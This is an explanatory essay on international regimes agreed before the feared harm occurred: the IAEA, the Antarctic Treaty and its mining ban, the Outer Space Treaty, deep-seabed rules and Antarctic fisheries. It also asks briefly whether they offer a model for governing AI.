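# International regimes created before the harm: Antarctica, outer space, the deep seabed and atomic energy, and whether they are a model for AI

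## Four international regimes agreed before the feared harm

An anticipatory regime is a set of international rules, or a body to run them, that states agree on before the harm they want to prevent has occurred on a large scale. The main examples all date from the Cold War: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and the rules for the deep seabed in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. People who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often look to such precedents, especially the IAEA.

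This section uses "regime" as Rabitz (2023) does in *Space Resources and the Politics of International Regime Formation*, to mean "functional rules regulating state conduct in a given issue area". A binding treaty is only one type of regime. A regime is anticipatory if governments agree to it before the harm they fear has happened. Governments often act after the harm instead. Fischer's *Looking back*, a retrospective on the IAEA's first thirty years, mentions two nuclear safety conventions that they adopted in response to the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl. Negotiators who meet after a disaster know what went wrong and have an alarmed public behind them, while those who meet before one have to rely on a forecast.

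Under the precautionary principle in international environmental law, governments need not wait for conclusive scientific proof of harm before acting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, dates the principle to the 1980s. The diplomats of 1956, 1959 and 1967 therefore could not have relied on it and had other reasons for acting early.

### What states feared and what they set up

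The IAEA grew out of fear of nuclear weapons and hope for nuclear power. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union give part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. Eight governments began drafting the agency's Statute in Washington in 1955, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them early the next year, according to Wedekind's (1997) chronology in *Years in Review*. A conference of 82 states approved the text in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. The agency, based in Vienna, was to spread civil nuclear technology and to check, through accounting and inspection known as safeguards, that nobody used its help for military purposes.

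In Antarctica the danger was a territorial dispute that could lead countries to send armed forces. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower (1958) said he did not want the continent to become "an object of political conflict" and invited eleven other countries to talks. All had done research there during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme due to end that December. The twelve countries met in Washington on 15 October 1959 and signed a treaty on 1 December. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, prohibits nuclear explosions, sets territorial claims aside and opens every station to inspection. It entered into force on 23 June 1961.

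The Outer Space Treaty came next, with the Antarctic Treaty as a model. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, describes the aim as preventing "a new form of colonial competition" and the damage that self-seeking exploitation might do. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft on 16 June 1966 and settled their differences by December, though they had been arguing about weapons in space since 1957. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect on 10 October. It rules out national claims to the Moon and other celestial bodies and bars weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

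The dispute over the deep seabed was about who would profit. In the 1970s, governments expected companies to start mining metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor soon, and developing countries feared that the few states with the technology would take everything. Their answer was Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes these minerals the common property of humanity and creates an International Seabed Authority to share out the gains. Industrialised states disliked these terms, and the Convention took effect only in November 1994, a few months after a further agreement softened them.

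Wedekind's chronology, the treaty texts and the State Department's history supply most of the dates in this timeline.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb and drops two on Japan |
| 1946 | The UN's Atomic Energy Commission starts work on international control and never reaches agreement |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first nuclear weapon |
| 1952 | Britain tests a nuclear weapon, the United States a hydrogen bomb |
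| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an international atomic energy agency |
| 1957 | The IAEA Statute takes effect in July; the Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first satellite, in October |
| 1958 | The United States begins high-altitude nuclear explosions |
| 1959 | Twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty (in force 1961) |
| 1963 | The Partial Test Ban Treaty outlaws nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space |
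| 1967 | The Outer Space Treaty opens for signature and takes effect |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature (in force 1970) |
| 1979 | States conclude the Moon Agreement, which no major space power joins |
| 1982 | The Convention on the Law of the Sea opens for signature |
| 1991 | The Antarctic Treaty states agree to ban mining in Antarctica (in force 1998) |
| 1994 | A new agreement revises the seabed terms; the Convention takes effect |

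### How early each regime came

States can act early in three senses. They may act before a capability exists, before anyone deploys an existing capability, or before a technology already in use causes the harm they fear. A single treaty can contain rules of more than one kind.

Seabed mining is the clearest case of rules made before a capability existed. No company had mined the deep seabed commercially in 1982, and Rabitz could still write in 2023 that large-scale commercial mining there would be a first in history. Negotiating so early meant relying on the forecasts of the 1970s, which, according to Rabitz (2023), in *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction*, combined an expected shortage of minerals on land with too much optimism about how easily the nodules could be brought up. Governments fought for years over the revenue they expected from mining, but interest faded in the 1980s once the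 technical difficulties were plain, and the industry did not appear.

The record in space is more mixed, because nuclear devices had already gone off there. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) lists 17 American and Soviet high-altitude explosions between 1958 and 1962. Nine were above 100 kilometres, the usual boundary between the atmosphere and space. The most powerful of the nine, the American Starfish Prime test of July 1962, yielded 1.4 megatons at an altitude of 400 kilometres. Explosions in the series created artificial radiation belts around the Earth, which badly damaged several satellites. In one case the trapped particles remained in significant numbers for years, according to NASA's *Space Weather Events Linked to Human Activity*.

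The 1963 test ban dealt with those explosions, but only after the damage. The 1967 treaty banned stationing nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had done so, though both already had the rockets and warheads. Its ban on military bases on the Moon came at an earlier stage of the technology, two years before anyone walked there.

In Antarctica, too, the military rules came before deployment. All three states that had nuclear weapons in 1959 signed the treaty, and none had exploded one on the continent. But some signatories had asserted territorial claims long before, and the treaty could at most stop the dispute over them from getting worse.

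Of the four regimes, the IAEA has the weakest claim to have preceded the harm. By the time it opened, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and three states had nuclear weapons. In 1946, in a first attempt at control, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity. The Soviet Union wanted a convention banning atomic weapons instead, and the talks failed. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, points out that the agency's Statute came more than ten years after the idea of control.

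The Agency was almost too early for civil nuclear power, though. Fischer, who worked there from 1957 to 1981, recalls that competitive nuclear electricity was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined and that the Agency at first had "nothing to safeguard". The French member of its board reportedly called the enterprise premature. The staff kept busy with technical assistance and the promotion of radioisotopes, neither of which is mentioned in the Statute, according to Fischer.

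In 1957 the spread of weapons to more countries, possibly through civil programmes, still lay ahead. The technology was already in use. The Soviet Union had opened a nuclear power plant at Obninsk in 1954, and the United States was making bilateral agreements to share its know-how. The Agency was therefore early only in that it preceded this particular harm. France tested a weapon in 1960, China did so in 1964, and India exploded what it described as a peaceful device in 1974. President Kennedy had warned that more than twenty countries might have the capability by the mid-1970s.

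### How the treaties work

A state that signs a treaty is bound by it only after ratification, often following a vote in parliament. Seventy states signed the IAEA Statute on 26 October 1956, but when Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) wrote *Atoms for Peace* the following April, too few had ratified it for the Agency to exist, so they described it in the future tense. Twenty-six states had ratified by the day the Agency came into existence.

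Each treaty sets its own threshold for taking effect. The Antarctic Treaty required ratification by all twelve signatories. The United States ratified in August 1960, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, and then waited ten months for the last of the others. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five ratifications, provided that they included the American, British and Soviet ones. A high threshold lets any signatory delay the treaty, but it also guarantees that no important state stays outside while the rest are bound. A low threshold brings the rules into force sooner, but they may cover fewer countries. The State Department's list for the Outer Space Treaty shows 91 signatures but only 62 ratifications, plus 36 accessions, the route for states that had not signed in time.

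Outer space and the deep seabed are areas beyond national jurisdiction, places over which no state has generally recognised sovereignty. The seabed and subsoil beyond national limits are legally called "the Area". Antarctica fits this description only partly, because several states still claim parts of it. The description does not apply to the IAEA's work, because reactors stand on the territory of sovereign states, as do the data centres that run AI.

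The 1982 Convention applies the principle of the common heritage of mankind to the Area, under which the resource belongs to no state and all are to share in the benefits. The Outer Space Treaty uses a looser phrase, "the province of all mankind", which Rabitz considers ambiguous enough to support either free-market mining or compulsory sharing. The Moon Agreement uses the stronger "common heritage" wording and has attracted only eighteen parties. Leading members of the Antarctic system have opposed applying the principle to Antarctica.

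A consensus rule means that a decision passes only if no member formally objects. In the Antarctic regime, only the Consultative Parties take part in decisions, and measures need the approval of all those entitled to attend. The Consultative Parties are the twelve original members and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. Twenty-nine of them met in Hiroshima in May 2026, according to the Ministry of the Environment of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). Canada, Belarus and Türkiye had asked for consultative status, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan reported "no consensus on the requests". In principle admission depends on scientific work, but any existing Consultative Party can block it, and Opinio Juris' *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026) concludes that political discretion decides how much the science counts.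 The consensus rule protects every member from being outvoted, but it also makes a regime hard to change.

Finally, the regimes differ in whether they set out principles or created a body with powers. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties are mainly lists of duties that governments carry out themselves. The Antarctic Treaty had no permanent secretariat until 2004, and its members inspect one another's stations. In January 2026, American inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, among others. The United States was content to rely on its own tracking systems to check for weapons in orbit. The IAEA and the Seabed Authority, by contrast, have staff, budgets and governing councils.

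Even an international body with formal powers may have few ways to make states comply. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that the IAEA can inspect facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions. They contrast the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union violated that convention by building a secret weapons programme, which the world learned about from defectors. The comparison is a strong argument for inspectors but not a conclusive one, because an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's covert nuclear work in 2002 and IAEA inspections confirmed the breach only afterwards.

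### The comparison with AI

Companies already sell AI systems around the world, so for most uses the only early step left is to act before large-scale harm. Some proposals would act earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would agree, before the capability exists, not to develop superintelligence. Its precedents include the international protocol against blinding laser weapons.

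Sceptics reply that AI lacks the political conditions for such agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the argument that states disagree about the risks of AI, whereas they responded to the bombing of Hiroshima with unity. This overstates the unity of the 1940s. Governments shared the alarm after Hiroshima, but the UN's commission spent three years failing to turn it into an agreement. The regimes for Antarctica and space came later, between rivals who trusted each other very little. Alarm alone does not explain the early agreements. What made them possible, and does AI meet those conditions?

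## The Antarctic Treaty: setting territorial claims aside

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Their claims covered most of the continent. Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom claimed much the same coast on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. A large sector facing the Pacific was unclaimed.

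The United States recognised none of these claims. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) traces this position to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that discovering land gives no title to it unless settlement follows, which the polar climate ruled out. From 1934, American diplomats also reserved any rights that American explorers might have earned. The Soviet Union also refused to recognise any claim and reserved its own rights. It demanded a part in any agreement on Antarctica, on the grounds that a Russian naval expedition under Bellingshausen had discovered the continent in 1820. Both superpowers therefore held that they could go anywhere in Antarctica without asking permission, and that they might yet claim some of it.

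In 1948 the State Department proposed that the United States and the seven claimants merge their claims under a joint administration, but every claimant except Britain and New Zealand turned it down. American officials then worked quietly towards a US claim. By May 1957, according to the draft policy in Boggs's *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (1957), the question was "not whether to assert a claim but when". The draft set a target date of 1 January 1959, and one of its objectives was to keep out "our most probable enemies".

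### Soviet stations and the American change of mind

The International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month scientific programme in 1957 and 1958, gave any participating country a reason to build stations in Antarctica, and Soviet expeditions had already begun work there in late 1955. The CIA's intelligence estimate *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (February 1958) counted five Soviet bases, all in the sector that Australia claimed, with a sixth on the way. Soviet officials had said several times that they meant to stay after the programme ended.

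The US government was divided over how to respond. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to claim territory as soon as possible and to give the Soviet Union no say in running the continent. The State Department wanted a treaty that included the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council (1958) on 6 March that he had at first sided with the Chiefs but had come to think that nobody could push the Soviets out without using force. He added that an American claim would at once provoke rival ones. When Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Chiefs, objected to Soviet membership, Eisenhower reminded him that only force could remove a Soviet base once it existed. Burke replied that he doubted that bases in Antarctica were practicable at all.

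The CIA's estimate strengthened the State Department's case. CIA analysts expected the Soviet government to attend a conference unless the United States claimed territory first. They also expected the Soviets to ignore any regime that other countries set up without them. If the analysts were right, the United States probably could not both make a claim and get a treaty. Eisenhower chose the treaty, and the invitations went out in May.

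### What the Americans thought Antarctica was worth

American officials did not think Antarctica was especially valuable. The 1957 draft described the continent as having "little or no present economic value", but allowed that new knowledge or technology might change that. The CIA doubted that minerals would influence Soviet decisions, because they would be so hard to reach and extract. It had no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible uses of scientific data, and considered missile tests or submarine bases unlikely.

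Dulles agreed that no military use was likely in the immediate future, but he worried about what might happen over "the next twenty years or more". He compared Antarctica with Alaska, which few Americans had thought useful when their government bought it. This is an unusually clear example of anticipatory reasoning in diplomacy. At the same meeting Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, sensibly objected that governments should conclude an agreement when they proposed to enforce it, not years earlier. The minutes record no real answer, only Eisenhower's remark that inspection would be a very tough problem.

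These are American documents, so they are only indirect evidence of what the other eleven governments believed. According to Dulles, Argentina and Chile felt far more strongly about their claims than any estimate of the land's value would explain. He expected so much trouble over the peninsula that he was ready to leave it out of the agreement, and the Council added a footnote to its policy allowing for that.

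### Article IV, clause by clause

Representatives of the twelve countries held 60 confidential meetings before the formal conference opened in October 1959. The solution they reached also covered the peninsula, so the footnote proved unnecessary. Muntean credits a Chilean, Julio Escudero, with the idea that the claimants would keep their claims but not enforce them. Unlike the 1948 plan, which required them to pool their sovereignty, Escudero's did not require anyone to give up a legal position.

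Article IV turns this idea into law. Its first paragraph, in the official text published by the United Nations, consists of three disclaimers about what signing the treaty means:

- A state that has claimed territory does not renounce its claim. This protected the seven claimants.
- A state that has a "basis of claim", such as past exploration, does not renounce or weaken it. This protected the United States and the Soviet Union, which had claimed nothing but wanted to keep the option.
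- No state changes its position on whether it recognises anyone else's claim. This protected every government that rejected the claims.

Under the second paragraph, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) describes the whole article as preserving the status quo.

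The treaty nearly omitted the disclaimer about recognition. On 16 October 1959, the day after the conference opened, the French delegation produced a draft of Article IV without it. Phleger, in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, reported telling the French that the provision was essential. If the treaty had protected claims without also protecting the position of states that rejected them, a claimant could later have argued that the United States had accepted its title by signing.

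McMurdo Sound shows how the article works in practice. New Zealand claims the surrounding territory, and the US Navy had built a large base there for the Geophysical Year. Before the treaty, every routine act there had a legal meaning. In 1934 the British ambassador complained on New Zealand's behalf that an American expedition in the region had set up a post office and used a radio without a licence. Letting such acts pass might have looked like consent. The Americans were uneasy too. Burke feared that the Navy was "building a house on someone else's lot", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958).

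Under Article IV, New Zealand still claims the land, and the United States still denies that the claim is valid. The United States also keeps any rights it acquired before the treaty took effect. Another year at McMurdo does not strengthen the American case or weaken New Zealand's, and a New Zealand station next door would not strengthen New Zealand's claim either. New Zealand therefore doesn't need to protest each time the Americans put up a building, and they can build without asking its permission.

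The United States gave up the claim it had been preparing, including to the sector that no other country wanted. New Zealand gave up any practical chance of controlling what the Americans did on land New Zealand regarded as its own. Both losses were modest, and each government could truthfully tell its legislature that it had conceded no point of law. The same reasoning applied to Australia and the Soviet Union, which had stations in Australia's sector, though these two governments trusted each other much less.

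Article IV did not resolve the dispute. Oxman (1989), in *Evaluating the Antarctic Minerals Convention*, writes that the treaty "sidesteps the problem", which returns whenever governments consider an activity the treaty does not cover, as later happened with fishing and minerals. Beck notes that some commentators saw 1959 as a lost opportunity to settle sovereignty or put the continent under international control. The failure of 1948 makes it doubtful that this opportunity existed.

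The freeze also lasts only as long as the treaty does. Argentina and Chile, wary of losing their claims, wanted a ten-year agreement. The final text has no end date, though it allowed any voting member to call for a review conference after thirty years. Muntean points out that, contrary to common belief, the treaty does not expire or come up for renewal in 2048.

### Soldiers, explosions and inspectors

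With the claims set aside, the military rules were easier to agree on. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but permits military personnel and equipment for research and other peaceful work. The American delegation needed that exception because the Navy carried the country's scientists and supplies. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, part of the delegation's instructions, put peaceful use with this exception first among the conditions for signing, followed by inspection and the freezing of claims.

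Nuclear explosions caused the most trouble. The governments had already agreed to ban nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. Four days into the conference, as the historian Ryan Musto recounts in Americas Quarterly, the Argentine delegation surprised the others by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions because of the danger of fallout. The ban would cover "peaceful" explosions for research or engineering, which American officials thought might one day help to open up the continent. The Americans suspected that Argentine diplomats were using the issue against Argentina's president. But other Southern Hemisphere delegations liked the idea, and New Zealand added a ban on dispersing radioactive waste.

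By 3 November the conference was discussing a weaker text from Argentina and Australia, which would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records that the Soviet delegates preferred a complete ban. They argued that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, presumably because a non-military explosion would look much like a weapons test. They could also accept a treaty with no article on explosions. Chile and New Zealand also favoured a ban.

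The United States gave way, and Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Musto attributes the retreat partly to what the Americans stood to lose if the conference collapsed: a propaganda victory, a way of keeping Soviet missiles out, and a barrier against an unregulated Chinese presence. Argentina, which had a disputed claim and no nuclear weapons, got a stricter rule than the leading nuclear power wanted because the Americans needed its signature. Their instructions were not to sign without all seven claimants and the Soviet Union.

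The ban did not cover nuclear reactors, and from 1962 to 1972 the United States ran a defective one at McMurdo that contaminated more than 12,000 tons of soil. The nuclear explosions that the negotiators had argued about never happened in Antarctica.

Article VII gives each voting member the right to appoint observers, who may enter any station or installation at any time and inspect ships and aircraft where they unload. Members may also inspect from the air. Each member must give notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel it sends. An American observer can visit a Russian station in the Australian sector without asking Australia, so inspection too depends on setting sovereignty aside. In 1964 President Johnson reported to Congress on the first unannounced American inspection of other countries' stations.

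Observers can report what they find but cannot penalise anyone. The State Department had wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes that consultation failed to settle. Under the final treaty, a dispute goes to the Court only if all the states involved agree. Quarles had warned against any agreement with the Soviets that was not enforceable, and the treaty was weak by that standard. Some American senators doubted that the Soviets would keep their word, and the Senate approved ratification by 66 votes to 21.

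Even then, it was uncertain how far this success would extend to other places. Musto (2019), in *The Eisenhower Administration and the Origins of Regional Denuclearization*, finds that the United States opposed nuclear-free zones in inhabited regions but was more interested in them where nobody lived. The related article *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) adds that American officials first justified the Antarctic rules as an isolated case, though some soon saw wider possibilities, later pursued in the Outer Space Treaty. Both findings suggest that the two governments accepted intrusive inspection in Antarctica because they had so little to hide there.

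### Who gets a vote

The twelve original Consultative Parties have a permanent vote. Under Article IX, a later member keeps its vote only while it continues its research, for example by running a station or sending expeditions. The United States had wanted to bar countries with "merely political interest" from joining, according to the State Department's instructions. The final text lets any member of the United Nations join, but gives it a vote only if it does research in Antarctica.

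Countries outside the group had objected before the treaty. India suggested a UN debate on Antarctica in 1956 because it worried that the continent might become an area of East-West tension or a nuclear test site. It did not press the proposal because of opposition, "particularly from Latin American countries", as Dutt (1959) explained in a telegram to the Indian embassy in Buenos Aires. Eisenhower's administration also wanted to keep the UN out, for fear that unrelated quarrels would decide Antarctic questions.

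Malaysia revived the challenge in the 1980s. Its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the General Assembly in 1982 that uninhabited lands such as Antarctica belonged to the international community, and that the countries claiming them should hand them over to the UN or act as trustees for everyone. The Assembly took up "the question of Antarctica" the following year. Critics objected that a dozen states, several of them relying on claims from the colonial era, had made rules for a continent in which all had an interest. Article IV preserved those claims while forbidding new ones, even by countries that had not been independent in 1959. The research requirement in effect denied most poor countries a vote, since few could afford a polar station. Critics also objected that South Africa, then under apartheid, had a permanent vote.

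The treaty's members replied that any UN member could join and that any country willing to do the work could earn a vote. India and Brazil earned votes in 1983 and China in 1985. The National Science Foundation, which runs the American Antarctic programme, noted when the treaty had 46 members that they represented about two-thirds of the world's population. The members also argued that the treaty kept the peace for everyone, and that replacing it would reopen the sovereignty dispute. For several years most of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica. According to Oxman, the system rested on the premise that only states with substantial interests and activities in Antarctica should regulate it, and global negotiation would have challenged that premise.

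The members' strongest argument is about sovereignty. The seven claimants had signed on condition that their claims survived, and a UN takeover would have ended that protection. The members' argument that their group is open to others is weaker, as the failed applications at Hiroshima show. Half of the treaty's 58 members have no vote, according to the Odessa Journal. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that China and Russia have blocked Canada's application and that Ukraine has blocked Belarus's. India has argued that the members should admit all the current applicants or none. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote.

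## How the Antarctic regime changed: from planned mining to a mining ban

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains no rule about minerals. A mining company normally gets its rights from the state that owns the ground, so the negotiators could hardly have discussed permits without reopening the ownership dispute that Article IV was meant to set aside.

Mining came up again in the early 1970s, and the oil crisis of 1973 made it urgent. *Legal Aspects of Mineral Exploitation in Antarctica* (Francioni 1986) recounts that several governments thought commercial mining would breach the treaty because it would disturb research and pollute the continent. Others replied that the treaty allows any peaceful use, including mining. Most of the Consultative Parties came to accept the second view. In 1977 they urged their own nationals and all other states to stay away from the minerals until the Parties had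 agreed on rules. Francioni regards this moratorium as voluntary restraint without legal force, intended to prevent an unregulated race. Negotiations on a convention began in Wellington in June 1982 and took six years.

### Negotiating over minerals that nobody had found

Geologists knew of no deposit worth mining. Rabitz writes that most of what they know about Antarctic minerals is still inferred. The Transantarctic Mountains may hold copper, cobalt and gold, and a rock formation called the Dufek Intrusion may hold platinum-group metals, but the climate is so harsh and the distances so great that mining would be profitable only if prices rose drastically. According to Francioni, the alarm about oil supplies had also faded by 1986, but the talks continued.

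Arthur Watts, a legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, argued that the time to hold the talks was before anyone found anything, because a discovery would have made them far harder. If a survey ship had found a large oilfield off the Antarctic Peninsula, Argentina, Chile and Britain would each have defended a claim to the oil. The home government of the company that found it would have wanted a quick permit, and countries with no claim would have wanted a share. Without a discovery, no government could tell whether a given rule would cost it money or earn it some. Scholars call this a veil of uncertainty.

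Nobody can test Watts's argument, because the discovery was never made. The members also had reason to hurry because having their own mining rules would make them harder to displace. In March 1983 the non-aligned countries, meeting in New Delhi, resolved that any exploitation of Antarctic resources should benefit all mankind, and the prospect of mining strengthened Malaysia's campaign at the United Nations.

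### How the 1988 convention would have worked

The negotiators finished the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) on 2 June 1988. It prohibited any mineral activity beyond prospecting until the members had opened the area concerned. A company could prospect, which meant surveying and taking only samples, if the government backing it gave nine months' notice.

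Opening an area to mining would require a consensus in a new commission, so any member could keep the area closed. If no member objected, a committee of ten states would take charge of the area. For the Dufek Intrusion, in a sector that both Argentina and Britain claim, the committee would have consisted of those two, two other claimants, the United States, the Soviet Union and four more states without claims. A company would then apply to the committee for an exploration permit. Approval would require two-thirds of the committee, including a majority of the four claimants and a majority of the other six. The company would need another permit to start production.

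The environmental tests applied at every stage. The members needed enough information to judge that the activity would not cause significant harm to air, water, wildlife or climate. Safe technology and the capacity to monitor the site and respond to an accident also had to exist. The operator would be strictly liable for environmental damage, meaning liable even without negligence. But the negotiators left the details of liability to a later protocol, and no company could apply for a permit until that protocol was in force for its sponsor.

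These conditions were strict, and CRAMRA might well have kept miners out for decades. Environmental groups nevertheless thought it would encourage mining, because a procedure for approving mines would give companies a reason to prospect and governments a reason to want mines approved.

### Australia and France refuse to sign

In practice, CRAMRA could not take effect unless all seven claimants and both superpowers joined, because they were needed to fill its committees. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. The French government took the same position under pressure from a campaign led by the underwater film-maker Jacques Cousteau. The two governments proposed a full environmental agreement instead.

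Two accidents had helped to change the politics. In January 1989 the Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Environmental concern was only one of Australia's motives. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, also disliked giving up control over minerals, and any income from them, in territory that Australia claimed.

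Britain and the United States defended CRAMRA for some time, but they could not bring it into force without Australia and France. On 4 October 1991 the members signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty in Madrid. The Madrid Protocol makes the continent a natural reserve and requires environmental assessment of activities there. Article 7 reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

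Watts's reasoning applies even better to this ban than to the convention it replaced. No company had a mine or a permit to lose, so the ban's supporters gave up very little. The ban was also much simpler than the convention. Liability, for example, proved difficult even without mining. The members agreed on an annex about liability for environmental emergencies in 2005, but twenty years later it had still not taken effect. But it took real oil spills to move governments from regulating mining to banning it, so the ban was only partly a result of foresight.

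### What can happen in 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. From that year, fifty years after the Protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, Article 25 gives any Consultative Party the right to call a review conference. If no party calls one, the ban continues.

Before that date, the Consultative Parties can lift the ban only if all of them agree to the change and then ratify it. They can still use this procedure afterwards.

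A review conference could adopt an amendment with fewer votes. It would need a majority of all the parties, including at least 20 of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Any seven of those 26 could therefore defeat the proposal, which means the seven states with territorial claims could block it together. Ratification would be harder, because it requires three-quarters of the Consultative Parties at the time (22 of today's 29), including every one of the original 26. An amendment lifting the ban must also contain binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable, and those rules must protect the legal positions that Article IV preserves, so the parties would in effect have to negotiate CRAMRA again.

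The American government did not want to give other states a permanent veto, so in 1991 it obtained an exit clause. If a conference adopts an amendment to the ban and the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may leave the Protocol on two years' notice. The earliest departure by this route would be in 2053. No state could use it alone, because twenty of the 26 states would first have to vote for a mining regime.

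The exception for scientific research is a more immediate problem. A ship mapping the rock under the Weddell Sea uses the same seismic equipment whether its crew is studying the continent's history or looking for oil. The Russian state company Rosgeo has run such surveys for years, and in 2020 it announced an estimate of about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas in Antarctic waters. When British members of parliament raised the matter in 2024, a minister replied that Russia had assured the treaty's members that the work was scientific. Inspectors cannot determine a government's intentions by examining its ship's equipment. If Watts was right, even honest surveys carry a risk, because the ban will be harder to keep once people know the value of the minerals it puts off limits.

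### Marine reserves and krill

Antarctic fisheries have a separate convention, signed in 1980 and in force since April 1982. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) describes it as a response to potential threats from growing commercial interest. However, Soviet trawlers had already depleted the marbled rockcod around South Georgia before it was signed. The convention created the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union, and which also decides by consensus.

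In 2009 CCAMLR's members promised to create a network of marine protected areas, where they would restrict or ban fishing. They have created two, a small one near the South Orkney Islands and one of about two million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, agreed in 2016. According to *Antarctic ecosystems on the line* (For the Ocean, 2025), the four further proposals would together cover 4.6 million square kilometres, or 13% of the Southern Ocean.

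CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) records why these proposals are stuck. Russia objected that the proposals contained no evidence of a threat from fishing or climate change that made reserves urgent. Most members answered that the precautionary approach does not require identifying a threat first. Russia wanted to suspend discussion of new reserves until the members rewrote the general rules. China asked for better baseline data, complete monitoring plans and a fixed end date for each reserve. Nineteen members backed the East Antarctica proposal, which its supporters had been revising for twelve years.

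A sharper dispute concerns krill, the small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. The figures below cover the fishery's Atlantic sector, which includes the Antarctic Peninsula, and come from CCAMLR's report and The Fish Site, a trade publication.

| Measure | Tonnes of krill |
|---|---|
| Estimated biomass, 2019 survey | about 63 million |
| Overall catch limit | 5.61 million |
| Trigger level, the ceiling until CCAMLR divides the overall limit among smaller areas | 620,000 |
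| Catch in the 2024/25 season | 624,917 |
| Part of that catch from Peninsula waters | about 362,000 |
| Former cap for Peninsula waters, which lapsed in late 2024 | 155,000 |

The total catch is tiny compared with the biomass, and China argued that nobody had shown any harm from it. The other side worries about where the boats fish. CCAMLR's Scientific Committee advised that the concentration near the Peninsula was not precautionary, and that the old rule spreading the catch would have prevented it. The trigger level does little to ease that worry, because it is only the sum of the largest past catches in each area and is not linked to a stock assessment.

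Walters (2026) reports in *The krill crisis* that China and Russia blocked renewal of the old rule. In the official record, Australia and the United States blame only "one Member", which they do not name. China replied that the rule had expired under its own terms and that going back to it was "definitely not a choice". The majority was also using its veto, with Chile refusing to support any catch above the trigger level without a reserve around the Peninsula. China complained that linking the two had prevented agreement on either.

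In 2026 the fishery reached the trigger on 12 August and closed more than three months early, its second early closure in a row. CCAMLR's annual meeting ended on 30 October with no new reserve and no new krill rules (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). Brazil and Uruguay supported the Peninsula reserve that Argentina and Chile had proposed (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Neither Heath's article nor the campaigners' statement in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) names the states that objected this time.

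The campaigners took some encouragement from the main governments' agreement to hold an extra meeting before the 2027 session and from China's proposal for a reserve of its own. Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, is more suspicious, noting that China was also seeking changes to the conservation rules that resemble Russia's.

### The treaty meetings of 2025 and 2026

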